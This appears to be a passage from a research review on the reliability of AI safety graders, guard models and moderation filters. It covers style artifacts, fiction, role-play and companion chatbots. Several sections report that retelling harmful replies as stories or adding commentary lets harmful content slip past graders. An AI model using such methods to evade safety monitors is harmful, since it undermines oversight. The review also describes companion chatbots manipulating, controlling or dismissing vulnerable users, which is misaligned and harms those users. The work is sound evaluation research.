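Every reply appears in both forms, so the comparison is paired and differences between replies can't affect it. For each grader and added text, the researchers counted how many verdicts moved from unsafe to safe and how many moved the other way. McNemar's test then gave the probability of a split at least that uneven if both directions were equally likely.

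Some of the added texts were commentary, such as moral remarks, that made no new claim. They flipped 2.1% of correct verdicts for GPT-4o-mini with a general rubric and 1.7% for Llama Guard 4, four to five times those graders' noise floors. They flipped at most 0.6% for the other language models. The guard model gpt-oss-safeguard-20b showed no effect from any of the nine texts. Its highest flip rate was 1.2%, while its verdicts changed on 1.5% of the original replies when it graded them again. Added text that made a new claim had larger effects on GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4, at worst flipping about a fifth of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on harmful replies.

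The evidence on pure commentary is weaker than the evidence on the larger effects. After the researchers corrected for testing nine texts on each grader, no single piece of commentary caused a statistically significant shift towards error, and they call these results suggestive. But the flip rate counts only new errors, so it understates how much graders respond to tone. One piece of commentary led Claude Haiku 4.5 to correctly change its verdict to "unsafe" on ten harmful replies it had passed, although nothing in the replies themselves had changed. No verdicts moved the other way, so the flip rate was zero.

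Replacing the general rubric with a shorter one removed most of the largest effect. The shorter rubric told GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and framing and grade only whether actionable harmful content was present. With the same model, replies and added text, the flip rate fell about tenfold, to 1.7%. The general rubric had also told the model to judge content and not tone, so an evaluator can't assume that such an instruction works without measuring it.

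Zhou and colleagues had people check 100 of the flips, and the grader was wrong on 90. On the other ten, the benchmark's label was wrong, because role-play replies labelled as refusals contained usable harmful content. One researcher labelled every item and a colleague from the same lab relabelled 40, so the check was only partly independent. The larger flips were mostly on harmful content written as prose. None were on replies about malware, which look more like code, but the set had few of those.

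### Apologies and other artifacts in comparisons

Language models often apologise when they refuse a request, so an apology usually accompanies a safe reply. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested whether LLM judges treat the apology itself as a sign of safety. The study used 11 models from five families, all from 2024 or earlier, and 2,303 pairs of replies to 576 prompts on subjects such as self-harm and misinformation. For each pair, the judge chose the safer reply or declared a tie.

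The researchers tested five artifacts, their term for superficial features unrelated to safety. They added an apology, a fake source or a closing offer of further help, reworded the reply at greater length, or swapped the order of the two replies. In one experiment, the judge compared each reply with an altered copy of itself, so a tie was always the right answer. The result is the percentage of pairs in which the judge preferred the altered copy minus the percentage in which it preferred the original. The other experiment, which was closer to normal use, compared replies from two different models. The researchers altered all of one model's replies and measured how much its win rate changed.

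| Judge | Apology, reply against its own copy | Apology, shift in win rate | Order, shift in win rate | Votes changed on a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −4 | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | −15 | 3.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −29 | 0.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 18 | 4.2% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 13 | 0.7% |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 | 1.6% |

*A positive number means a preference for the apology or for the first reply shown. Shifts are in percentage points.*

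The figures for near-identical copies exaggerate the practical problem, because when two replies have the same content, even a slight preference for apologies can decide every pair. The shifts in win rate are smaller but still large enough to change which of two similar models looks safer. An apology shifted the win rate by more than 2 points for nine of the 11 judges. Length had little effect, with shifts of under 2.5 points, while a fake source lowered a model's win rate by up to 8 points.

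Repeating an evaluation would not remove these biases. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its votes on a rerun, but the win rates moved by only 0.5 points because the random changes mostly cancelled out. An apology shifts votes in one direction, so collecting more replies does not change its effect.

In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's tests, judges' agreement with human labels ranged from 62% to 71%, and judges with higher agreement were not consistently less sensitive to artifacts. If most of the safe replies in a labelled set contain apologies, a judge that rewards apologies will agree with the human labels on that set. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tested majority votes from a panel of three judges, chosen partly for their opposing biases. The panel was less sensitive to artifacts than most single judges, but apologies and the order of the replies still affected it.

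### How much small flip rates matter

Most of the graders in Zhou and colleagues' study barely changed their verdicts, so shortcuts may be a defect of a few products rather than a general problem. Pure commentary has a tiny effect on a reported rate. If 10% of a model's replies are harmful, all of them carry commentary, and the commentary makes a grader miss 2.1% of the harmful replies it would otherwise catch, the reported rate drops from 10% to 9.8%. With the grader most affected in the study, it would drop to 8%, enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models if only one of them habitually adds commentary.

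Current models' verdicts also contain some noise. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, made trivial changes to the questions it gave nine frontier models, such as repeating a question or adding a random string of characters. On average, 2% to 9% of each model's verdicts changed. The researchers chose items likely to make judges uncertain, so the rates on ordinary replies are probably lower. On borderline texts, however, a style effect of 2% would be hard to tell from noise.

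Low flip rates show only that a grader is robust to the cues researchers tested. GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4 were most susceptible to different texts, so testing either one with only the text that most affected the other would have made it look much less susceptible. Zhou and colleagues used nine texts and mostly small or mid-sized graders, and did not test long conversations.

Adding a sentence of commentary also changes a reply much less than changing its register, which affects every sentence. The storytelling rewrites by Eiras and colleagues tripled the misses of HarmBench's grader. A grader's low flip rate on plain replies with an added sentence is therefore weak evidence that it will grade fiction reliably, and an evaluator who plans to grade fiction should run the same paired test on stories.

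### Training graders to ignore shortcuts

The oldest remedy is to add training examples in which the cue appears without the label. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to balance the identity terms most over-represented in toxic comments. The area under the curve on their test phrases rose from 0.952 to 0.960, while adding the same number of random passages lowered it to 0.946. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) found that a later Perspective model built with this technique was less biased but still had some bias. The method works only for cues that someone has already identified.

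Xiang and colleagues gave their classifier more detailed labels that marked the words that made a comment toxic. False alarms on harmless comments fell from 33% to 12%, while missed toxic comments rose from 4% to 10%. The improved classifier also reached a macro-F1 of 0.77 on a different social-media dataset it had not been trained on, which was competitive with systems built for that dataset. But it scores a text by its most toxic word or phrase, on the assumption that a post is at least as toxic as its worst part. That assumption suits short comments, but it would let one abusive line of dialogue in a novel determine the score of the whole chapter.

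Another approach adds counterfactual examples to the training data, made by changing as little of a text as possible so that its correct label flips. In principle, a classifier trained on both versions has to learn what changes the label. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) trained BERT classifiers with and without such examples and tested them on tweets containing gender or identity terms, taken from other datasets. For sexism, adding the examples raised macro-F1 from 0.57 to 0.65 and cut the false negative rate from 64% to 33%, but raised the false positive rate from 16% to 37%. Many of the edits had replaced a gendered or identity word, which may have taught the classifier to rely on those words even more.

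The result was better on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 test sentences that includes many harmless mentions of minorities. The hate-speech classifier's false positive rate there fell from 24% to 8%. Sen and colleagues recommend mixing different kinds of edits, such as inserting negations and replacing identity words.

*Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (Zhao, Patwa and colleagues, 2026) presents CADET, a classifier designed to separate style from hateful intent. CADET represents a post's motive, target, style and platform separately and bases its verdict only on the motive. During training, it switches the style between explicit and implicit and penalises any change in the verdict. When trained on explicit hate and tested on implicit hate, CADET reached a macro-F1 of 0.79 on a Twitter dataset, compared with 0.71 for the next best system.

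Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-4 rewrite 1,000 explicitly hateful tweets in implicit language and kept the 375 versions that people judged faithful to the original. CADET scored 0.76 on these, and HateBERT, an older hate-speech model, scored 0.56. The set as described contains only hateful posts, so it tests for missed hate but not false alarms.

It is less clear that the causal design produced the improvement. In one experiment, the full system's F1 of 0.99 fell to 0.75 when the researchers removed the penalty for style-dependent verdicts, but only to 0.89 when they removed that penalty and six other parts of the training objective. If each part contributed as they propose, removing more of them should have lowered F1 more. All four datasets consist of short posts, real or synthetic, so the experiments test transfer from explicit to implicit hate, not from posts to stories.

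## Fiction and the difference between depicting harm and doing it

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) analysed 573,453 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people held with a free version of ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to share. Users asked for fiction, broadly defined to include role-play, fan fiction and erotica, in 34% of the conversations. A language model classified the conversations, with 97% precision and 94% recall on 300 that the researchers had also read themselves.

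Two percent of the people who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations, and fiction's share of conversations falls to 7.1% if each user counts only once. The service required no account, which may have attracted people looking for explicit content, so other chatbots may see less fiction. But a grader has to score every conversation, even when many come from the same user.

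WildChat labels a conversation as toxic if OpenAI's moderation service or Detoxify flagged any turn in it. The label applies to 35% of the fiction conversations and, by Gupta and colleagues' counts, 7% of the others. Fiction therefore makes up about 71% of the English conversations labeled toxic. About a quarter of the fiction was sexually explicit, so many of the flags probably described the content correctly. Whether they also identified harm depends on what counts as harm in a story.

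### Three questions about one text

A text depicts harm if it shows a harmful act or reproduces harmful speech. It endorses harm if it presents the act or speech as good, justified or worth imitating. It enables harm if a reader could use it to do something dangerous that would otherwise be harder.

Each of these questions needs different evidence. A reader can usually tell from a single passage whether it depicts harm. Endorsement depends on the whole work, because a character, the narrator and the author may all disagree. Enablement depends on facts outside the text, such as whether a method works and how easily people can find it elsewhere. Some invented examples show how the answers can differ for the same text.

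| Text | Depicts harm | Endorses harm | Enables harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A murder scene in a detective novel | Yes | No | No |
| A bigot's speech in a novel that shows the damage he does | Yes | No | No |
| The same speech by the hero of a novel written to recruit extremists | Yes | Yes | No |
| A chapter in which a chemist correctly explains how to make a nerve agent, and nobody gets hurt | No | No | Yes |

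The murder scene is the easiest case. It would enable harm only if it described a workable method that readers could not easily find elsewhere, and few detective novels contain one.

The bigot's speech is harder, because it is word for word the same in both novels. A grader that receives only the speech can't tell the novels apart, and more training would not help, because the information isn't in its input. An evaluator who wants to measure endorsement has to decide how much surrounding text to include. Even someone who has read the whole book may be unsure whether the narrator is ironic or unreliable.

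The chemist's chapter contains no violence or insults, so a classifier trained on comments would probably pass it. If the steps and quantities are right, the chapter is dangerous even though it is fiction, because a reader can copy them out. It is harmless if the novelist made them up, but a grader would need a good deal of chemistry knowledge to tell the difference.

Whether a grader should flag the murder scene thus depends on whether its job is to find violence or dangerous instructions. An advertiser may not want to appear next to a gory scene, however firmly the novel condemns the killer, while someone testing whether a model helps people build weapons doesn't care about gore. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) tests models under several such criteria. One covers only how prominent sensitive expressions are in a text's surface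 wording. Another counts it as a mistake to block certain requests that mention harmful procedures, although, according to the paper, many real moderation systems could reasonably block them.

Real chats contain the same ambiguity. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) examines how often people abuse chatbots, using about 1.5 million user messages from 2023 with OpenAI's moderation labels. The researchers also searched the messages for hostile phrases, then examined 223 that the moderation service had flagged for harassment or hate but that contained none of the phrases. Only 18 of these (8%) attacked the chatbot. The rest asked it for toxic content, such as racist jokes or stories. A language model classified the messages, and one of the researchers rechecked 22 of them and agreed every time. These flags may well be correct for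 a service that looks for toxic content, but most of them are wrong as a measure of hostility towards the chatbot.

### Where severity scales place literary violence

A severity scale could in principle separate a detective novel from a threat. Microsoft's content filter rates text as safe, low, medium or high in each of four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It rates violent scenes in fiction as low if they come "without glorification, endorsement or mal-intent". The low level also covers limited hate speech in fiction and characters who plan or commit suicide. Microsoft's *Harm categories* sets out a finer scale from 0 to 7. Its example of level 2 self-harm is "Oedipus stabbed his eyes in despair". Detailed instructions for suicide are at level 6 and glorification of suicide is at level 7.

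According to Microsoft's guide to its model catalogue, the text filter blocks content rated medium or higher by default, so ordinary literary violence should pass. A customer can set the threshold to low, which would block such violence. The documentation describes low as the least restrictive setting, although it flags the most text, so a publisher could easily choose the wrong setting.

The definitions also overlap for graphic fiction. The low level includes "violent or graphic scenes" in fiction, and the medium level includes graphic depictions of violence and death at medium intensity. A graphic murder scene fits both, but the default filter allows low-level content and blocks medium-level content. The medium level also covers instructions for a violent act, so the label alone isn't enough to tell whether the filter blocked a gory chapter or a practical guide. The low level's example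 for violence is the opinion that physical punishment doesn't harm children, so a mild endorsement of violence gets the same rating as a fictional killing that no character approves of.

*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) presents a guard model that rates replies from 0 (safe) to 4 on 11 topics, drawing partly on Microsoft's guidelines. One of the seven dimensions behind the ratings runs from discussing harm to giving instructions for it to endorsing it. The rubric puts literary violence that isn't extremely graphic at level 2, defined as posing a risk of harm to users. It puts graphic descriptions of death at level 3, along with instructions for injuring people. Only level 0 counts as safe, so reducing the five levels to two labels makes a fairly restrained murder scene "unsafe".

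Designers of a single scale must also rank approval of harm against practical help with it. Microsoft's finer scale puts direct instructions for hurting a particular person at level 5 and praise for extreme violence at level 7. That order makes sense for website operators trying to limit propaganda, but for an evaluator worried about nerve agents, dry, accurate instructions are far more dangerous than an enthusiastic text without any.

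Evaluators can't use a grader's confidence as a substitute for severity. Yin and colleagues tested several guard models on 988 replies that experts had labelled for severity, and found that the probability the models gave to "unsafe" was only weakly related to severity. The models tended to be overconfident about milder replies. Raising the threshold for flagging a reply therefore wouldn't reliably clear mild fiction before more serious material.

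### Television scripts and over-flagging

Television scripts are a useful test of over-flagging because broadcasters have already judged them fit for an audience. Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, collected one real script from the first season of each of 81 popular shows. They also had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write about 9,900 scripts from synopses of 1,392 episodes. They ran all the scripts through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier that checks text against the company's policies. It scored each script in 11 categories and flagged it if any score passed that category's threshold.

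The endpoint flagged 69.1% of the real scripts, 18.6% of the scripts by GPT-3.5 and 17.2% of the scripts by GPT-4. It flagged half of the real scripts rated TV-PG, which means a show may not suit younger children, and 71% of those rated TV-14.

Violence was the main reason for the flags. The five shows whose GPT-3.5 scripts were flagged most were *Game of Thrones* and four superhero series. Flags were also more common for shows with higher age ratings and for genres such as crime and horror. So the endpoint seems to have been detecting what the scripts depict. It was less consistent in identifying the kind of harm. Synopses of episodes tagged as involving suicide scored very high for violence but well below the threshold for self-harm, although few episodes had that tag.

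Nobody labelled the scripts for harm, so 69% isn't a measured false positive rate. Mahomed and colleagues used broadcast television as their standard for acceptable content, and by that standard nearly all the flags on real scripts are false alarms. But most of those flags may correctly identify scripts that contain violence. The objection is then to a policy that treats depicted violence as a violation, and a more accurate classifier would enforce that policy more thoroughly.

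There are arguments on both sides of that policy. In Penn Engineering's *Censoring Creativity* (2024), Danaë Metaxa, one of the researchers, says that people need to talk about subjects such as self-harm, and that it isn't in a company's interest to make the enormous effort needed to handle them carefully. But a moderation service often has no information about who asked for a text or why, and some people present dangerous requests as stories. Blocking depictions catches some of these requests but also blocks much ordinary fiction. It would still miss the chemist's chapter, which depicts no harm.

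The gap between real and generated scripts is harder to interpret, because the real ones were about 20 times as long. They averaged 11,728 words, while the prompt for the generated scripts produced about 576 words on average in a pilot. A longer script has more room for a fight scene. Suppose that the endpoint flags a script whenever it would flag any 576-word passage in it, and that each passage has the same independent 18.6% chance of a flag as a GPT-3.5 script. The probability of a flag on a real script is then

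1 − (1 − 0.186)^20.4 ≈ 0.98

The observed 69% is well below this. Under the same assumptions, it corresponds to a 5.6% chance per passage, less than a third of the rate for GPT-3.5's scripts. The assumptions are crude, since violence is concentrated in certain shows and the endpoint may not have treated long texts as a series of passages. Still, length alone could explain a gap of this size, and the main analysis doesn't adjust for it.

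The researchers also ran each real script 60 times but each generated one only 20 times. They repeated the runs because the endpoint's scores varied. In their pilot, a script counted as flagged if at least one run flagged it. If the headline figures use the same rule, a borderline script with a 1% chance of being flagged on each run would count as flagged 45% of the time after 60 runs, but only 18% after 20.

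Differences in content probably contributed too. Prompts containing a long, scene-by-scene synopsis drew more flags than the scripts GPT-4 wrote from them, which suggests GPT-4 omitted or softened some of the plot. Some of GPT-4's outputs also included a refusal to write the requested scene, and a refusal is unlikely to draw a flag. For a fairer comparison, a researcher could cut the real scripts into passages of about 576 words and run every text the same number of times.

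All these figures describe a version of the endpoint that OpenAI replaced within weeks of the audit. The researchers' preliminary tests of the next version showed major changes, and they could apparently no longer run the old version. More recent measurements of OpenAI's service concern other kinds of text. In a 2025 audit of five commercial services, Hartmann and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Amazon's did slightly better than the rest, but that all five over-flagged reclaimed slurs and counter-speech. Counter-speech often repeats a hateful claim to reject it, so flagging it is much like flagging a novel for its villain's opinions. How often the current endpoint flags television scripts is still an open question.

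Some indirect evidence suggests that newer language models treat violence in books less crudely. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) examines how models describe books that have faced restrictions. The models mentioned sexual content in 87.5% of their responses about such books, although only about 60% to 70% of the books contain any. They seem to have learned to associate restriction with sexual content. They showed no similar blanket caution about violence. However, describing a book differs from grading its text, so a model could do well at one and badly at the other.

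### Harmful replies retold as stories

Graders can also make the opposite error and pass harmful content because it is written as a story. The storytelling rewrites by Eiras and colleagues, which tripled the misses of HarmBench's grader, also affected other graders.

| Grader | Harmful replies missed, original → story | Harmless replies flagged, original → story | All replies flagged, original → story |
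|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's grader | 6 → 18 | 11 → 7 | 55 → 39 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 → 35 | 5 → 2 | 30 → 17 |
| WildGuard | 1 → 6 | 6 → 3 | 55 → 47 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 → 1 | 6 → 9 | 54 → 58 |

*Counts out of 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies, calculated from the published error rates.*

Half of the replies were harmful both before and after they were turned into stories. But HarmBench's grader would show the harmful share falling from 55% to 39%, while Llama Guard 3 would show a slight rise.

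HarmBench's grader, ShieldGemma and WildGuard all became more lenient towards stories. They missed more of the harmful ones and flagged fewer of the harmless ones, much as they would with higher thresholds. Llama Guard 3 became stricter, but it had only three more false alarms and one fewer miss, which could easily be chance. The 12 additional misses by HarmBench's grader are much less likely to be chance. Even if it caught all six of the replies it had previously missed, and so newly missed 18 others, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.02.

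Eiras and colleagues also had the replies rewritten as news reports and as bullet points. The news style doubled the HarmBench grader's misses from 6 to 12, and bullet points added one. Neither style changed the number of misses by more than one for the other three graders. Storytelling had the largest effect on every grader whose misses increased noticeably.

The human relabelling supports these results because the relabellers could not see the old labels. But the labels are only "harmful" or "harmless", so they can't show whether rewriting made some instructions vaguer but still harmful. If it did, milder content would account for part of the increase in misses. Rewrites by one language model are also probably more alike than stories by many writers.

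Each text in this experiment began as a reply to a request, and the rewriting was meant to preserve its meaning. The experiment therefore tests whether graders still recognise a harmful answer in narrative form, which is close to the problem of the chemist's chapter. It provides little evidence about ordinary novels. Because the restyling is a covariate shift, training graders on more narrative examples might reduce the misses, but it would not settle the dispute over television scripts, which is largely about definitions.

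Some graders lean strongly towards one type of error even without a change of style. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models as content moderators, reports that Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless content on average and missed 8% of harmful content, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. The benchmark does not focus on fiction, but it shows how a one-sided test could mislead. OLMo-2-7B would probably look better on a set of harmless stories, and Llama-3.1-8B on a set of dangerous instructions in story form, so an evaluator needs both kinds of story to choose between them.

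### Injuries that readers could not settle

Training a grader on fiction from the start avoids much of the domain shift, but the question it is trained on may still lack a clear answer. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier built to filter the output of a story generator. The generator received three sentences of fan fiction and added a fourth, and the classifier checked whether the new sentence introduced an injury. An injury counted if it affected a living person or animal and was at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness, death and a revelation that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed also counted. This is purely a question of depiction, and the researchers chose it partly because people without special training could judge it.

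Their final classifier was trained on fan fiction and on passages that people had written to fool earlier versions. On 100,033 new passages, it missed two of the 2,447 that contained an injury. To achieve this, the researchers set the threshold at a score of 0.18%, and the classifier wrongly rejected 24.5% of the harmless passages. That was acceptable for a filter because the generator could produce another sentence. An evaluator who used the same classifier and threshold to measure how often stories contain injuries would report a rate of about 26% when the true rate was 2.4%, and fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

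Ziegler and colleagues list every injury in this test that any of four versions of the classifier missed. There were only four such passages, and the researchers considered just one clearly injurious. In another, a character welcomes Logan back and remarks that he didn't look so good the last time they met, which could mean he was hurt, ill or drunk.

Two people labelled each test passage, and a third settled any disagreement. The first two disagreed on 0.39% of the ordinary passages and on 10.2% of the passages that people had rewritten to slip an injury past the classifier. Many of those rewrites only implied the injury. In one, John tells Sara he will text her about the weather if he manages to wound a man, and the passage ends with his text predicting snow. Because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company, these labellers had no "unsure" option and had to call each borderline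 case an injury or not.

The figure of 0.39% understates how hard ordinary fiction is to label, because nearly all the passages contain no injury, and two people who answered "no" every time would never disagree. There were 391 disagreements, or about one for every six injuries. More training on fan fiction might help a classifier work out what John's text message means, but it would not settle what was wrong with Logan, since even the researchers who wrote the definition concluded only that the passage "probably qualifies".

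## Role-play and companion conversations

In role-play, a language model speaks as a character, the user answers as themselves or as a character of their own, and the conversation is unscripted. The user is part of the scene, so a villain can threaten them directly, whereas a reader of a short story watches the villain threaten someone else. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI are built around this kind of exchange, and many of their users treat the character as a friend or romantic partner.

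### Speaker, character and addressee

A language model might write a play in which a kidnapper tells his captive, "Nobody else will ever put up with you, so stay here with me." The model is the speaker, the kidnapper is the character and the captive is the addressee. The line shows the audience what sort of man the kidnapper is. In a companion app, a character might say the same words to a lonely user who has just mentioned dinner plans with her sister. The addressee is now a real person who may cancel her plans in response.

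The same line can be harmful in one conversation and harmless in another, like the bigot's speech that appears in two different novels. A grader that receives only the line will be wrong in one of the two cases. If a fraction q of the line's occurrences are harmful, the fraction it grades correctly can be at most the larger of q and 1 − q. Including the conversation in the grader's input can raise that limit.

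Sometimes a grader would need to know more than the conversation shows. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) quote a participant who asked a chatbot playing Walter White, the drug maker from the series *Breaking Bad*, whether he would rather die or go to prison. The chatbot chose death. The answer suits the character, and the participant may only have wanted to talk about the series. But the participant belonged to a group with high scores for depression, loneliness and anxiety, which a grader could not have known from the text.

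Harm can also build up over many turns. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) judges each of Replika's replies against the user's previous message, because validation that is supportive in an ordinary situation can be harmful in a high-risk one. In *When chatbots accommodate what AI companions optimize for in vulnerable conversations*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that Replika challenges users less once they have bonded with it. They point out that audits of individual outputs can't detect this pattern. Each agreeable reply may be harmless, and the problem is the lack of disagreement across the conversation.

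### Harms within a relationship

A companion can harm its addressee without depicting violence or enabling anyone to commit it. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) analysed 35,390 excerpts from conversations with Replika and derived a taxonomy of harmful behaviour from them. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionSafe*, use its 13 categories. Most of them, such as hate speech and self-harm, are familiar from general safety work, but four concern the relationship itself:

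- Control means open coercion, such as orders, threats or restrictions on whom the user sees.
- Manipulation is covert, and includes gaslighting, induced guilt and emotional blackmail.
- Disregard means dismissing the user's feelings, needs or boundaries.
- Infidelity covers behaviour that the user could reasonably experience as cheating, such as declaring love for someone else.

The sentence "I think I'm falling for someone else" is neither rude nor dangerous, and it counts as infidelity only if the character saying it and the user are already a couple. Some evaluators may not regard a chatbot's infidelity as a safety problem, but those who do need to give the grader information about the relationship.

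### How CompanionSafe builds its conversations

Liao and colleagues simulated both sides of the conversation. Claude Opus 5 split the 13 categories into 135 specific harmful behaviours, which the researchers reviewed. For each category, they drew 100 user profiles from combinations of attributes such as age, mood and family situation. GPT-4o then wrote a description of each user, a matching companion and a scenario designed to provoke one of the behaviours. This produced 1,300 settings.

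Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user and was instructed to pressure the companion. Ten language models took turns playing the companion and were not told what the test was for. Each setting was run separately with one, three, five and seven companion replies. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether the companion had shown the targeted behaviour and, if so, quoted the relevant replies as evidence.

On average, 9.8% of the one-reply dialogues were unsafe, compared with 28.1% of the seven-reply ones. Only 16% of the unsafe seven-reply dialogues went wrong at the first reply, so an evaluator who checked only first replies would miss most of the failures. About 4.6% of all seven-reply dialogues went wrong at the first reply, and the same risk at every reply would add up to 28% over seven, so the increase doesn't show that companions get more dangerous as a conversation goes on. The rates also depend heavily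 on which model simulates the user. In a smaller comparison, the overall unsafe rate was 18.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 5.1% with GPT-4o mini.

To make training and test data for graders, the researchers cut each unsafe dialogue at the first reply Claude had quoted. The conversation up to and including that reply became an unsafe example, and the part up to the companion's previous reply, if there was one, became a safe example. The test set has 857 items, 528 of them unsafe.

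### Guard models and LLM judges on companion dialogue

Some of the graders in the table received the 13-category policy, and others used their own built-in policies. CompanionGuard is a version of Llama Guard 3 that Liao and colleagues fine-tuned on 16,846 of their own examples.

| Grader | Unsafe items caught (of 528) | Safe items flagged (of 329) | F1 for unsafe | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
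| Llama Guard 3, own policy | 120 | 30 | 35.4 | – |
| Llama Guard 3, 13-category policy | 82 | 11 | 26.4 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3Guard, own policy | 249 | 110 | 56.1 | – |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 13-category policy | 244 | 62 | 58.5 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 375 | 118 | 73.5 | 51.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 434 | 146 | 78.3 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 498 | 241 | 78.6 | 55.9 |
| CompanionGuard | 390 | 89 | 77.5 | 68.3 |
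| Flagging everything | 528 | 329 | 76.2 | – |

*Counts calculated from the published accuracy and F1; those for Claude Sonnet 5 are approximate. Macro-F1 averages over the 13 categories and "safe".*

Llama Guard 3 missed 77% of the unsafe items with its own policy and 84% with the policy written for companions. The LLM judges caught far more of them, with F1 scores of 73 to 79, but a grader that flagged every item would score 76.2 because 62% of the items are unsafe. GPT-5.6 Luna, which has the highest F1 in the table, flagged 73% of the safe items.

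Guard models did worst on the relational harms. Llama Guard 3, with the 13-category policy, had an F1 of zero for control, manipulation, disregard and infidelity, but about 41 for both hate speech and substance abuse. Qwen3Guard also scored zero on all four, but it scored zero on hate speech too. Its prompt has a fixed policy template, so its zeros probably reflect mismatched category names more than a failure to detect relational harm. The model gpt-oss-safeguard scored 22.9 for control, 11.5 for infidelity, and zero for manipulation and disregard.

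A category's F1 gives credit only for items that the grader both flagged and put in the right category, so a guard model may have caught some manipulative replies but put them in another category. The LLM judges averaged between 44 and 48 on the four relational harms. They scored around 80 on infidelity, but the best of them scored only 12.9 on disregard. Disregard may be hard to recognise because it often consists of leaving out something a caring reply would have included.

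### A judge that disagrees with its own labels

All of these scores measure agreement with labels from Claude Sonnet 5. When Liao and colleagues ran the same model as a baseline, it matched only 72% of those labels, even though its labels had agreed almost perfectly with those of human annotators on 390 complete dialogues (Cohen's kappa of 0.95).

The two results come from different tasks. As the labeller, Claude read a whole dialogue and looked for one named behaviour. As a baseline, it read the dialogue only up to a certain reply and considered all 13 categories, with no hint about which to look for. The 72% therefore shows how much the verdict depends on the question and on how much of the conversation the grader sees, not how consistently Claude answers the same question.

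The safe labels look less reliable than the unsafe ones. Claude, used as a baseline, disagreed with about 44% of the safe labels but only 18% of the unsafe ones. A reply was labeled safe because it came just before the first reply that Claude had quoted, and nobody checked whether it was harmful in other ways. For example, a companion might belittle the user for two turns before giving the order that the scenario was meant to provoke. Alternatively, the baseline may overreact when a user is trying to provoke a harmful reply. People would have to label the 857 items to determine which explanation is right, because the human check covered verdicts on whole dialogues, not labels for single replies.

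If many of the safe labels are wrong, even a perfect grader would score well below 100%. CompanionGuard graded only about 13 more items correctly than Claude, and that lead could come from having learned the quirks of the labelling procedure. Every safe example comes from a dialogue that later went wrong, so the test can't measure how often these graders would flag an uneventful conversation.

### From simulated to real conversations

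Fine-tuning on companion dialogue raised Llama Guard 3's macro-F1 from 20.2 to 68.3. But the training and test items share a simulated user, a judge and a set of scenarios, so Liao and colleagues also tested CompanionGuard on two sets of real conversations.

In-genre training helped CompanionGuard on both sets of real chats, but much less than the simulated test suggested. CompanionHarm has 1,391 dialogues, 420 of them unsafe, labelled with the same 13 categories. CompanionGuard caught 133 of the unsafe ones (32%, down from 74% on the simulated test), while Llama Guard 3 with the same policy caught 71. CompanionGuard's macro-F1 was only slightly higher, at 19.1 compared with 17.3. The gains were larger on AICompanionBench, the other set, where macro-F1 rose from 23.3 to 41.5 and F1 for unsafe conversations from 30.4 to 59.3. On both sets, though, CompanionGuard's F1 for unsafe conversations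 was lower than flagging everything would give (46.4 on CompanionHarm and 87.7 on AICompanionBench).

### Twenty judges on Replika chats

Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) collected screenshots of Replika conversations from Reddit for *AICompanionBench*. They labelled 2,123 conversations with eight kinds of harm or "no harm", then tested 20 language models as judges. The models put between 26% and 86% of the conversations in the right category. Their false positive rates on the 465 harmless conversations ranged from 3% to 90%. None reached 80% precision on manipulation.

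One of the harmless conversations is a horror scene in which a man drags the user's character away while the Replika's character slips past a group of attackers. Some judges labeled it physical aggression, which Ren and colleagues count as an error. But their prompt defines physical aggression to include cases where the chatbot "simulates" physical force, as it arguably does here. The human annotator seems to have made an exception for role-play that wasn't in the judges' prompt. If so, the rubric needs to be clearer.

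The false positive rates are also hard to interpret because they don't match how the conversations were selected. Ren and colleagues kept only conversations that at least four of six screening models had flagged as unsafe, so the harmless ones should mostly be chats that look harmful. But the published rates for those six models imply that, on average, fewer than three flagged each harmless conversation. The screening and the benchmark must have used different runs or different ways of counting. The accuracy figures are probably too high, because the only annotator revised the labels after seeing the models' predictions.

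### Stage directions and excluded role-play

People who role-play in chat often put actions between asterisks. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found that these stage directions can trigger a grader. They argue that nobody can see psychological harm in a single reply, because the harm depends on the user and develops over time. They therefore count how often eight behaviours that may contribute to it occur over a conversation, such as claiming emotions or encouraging the user to replace human relationships.

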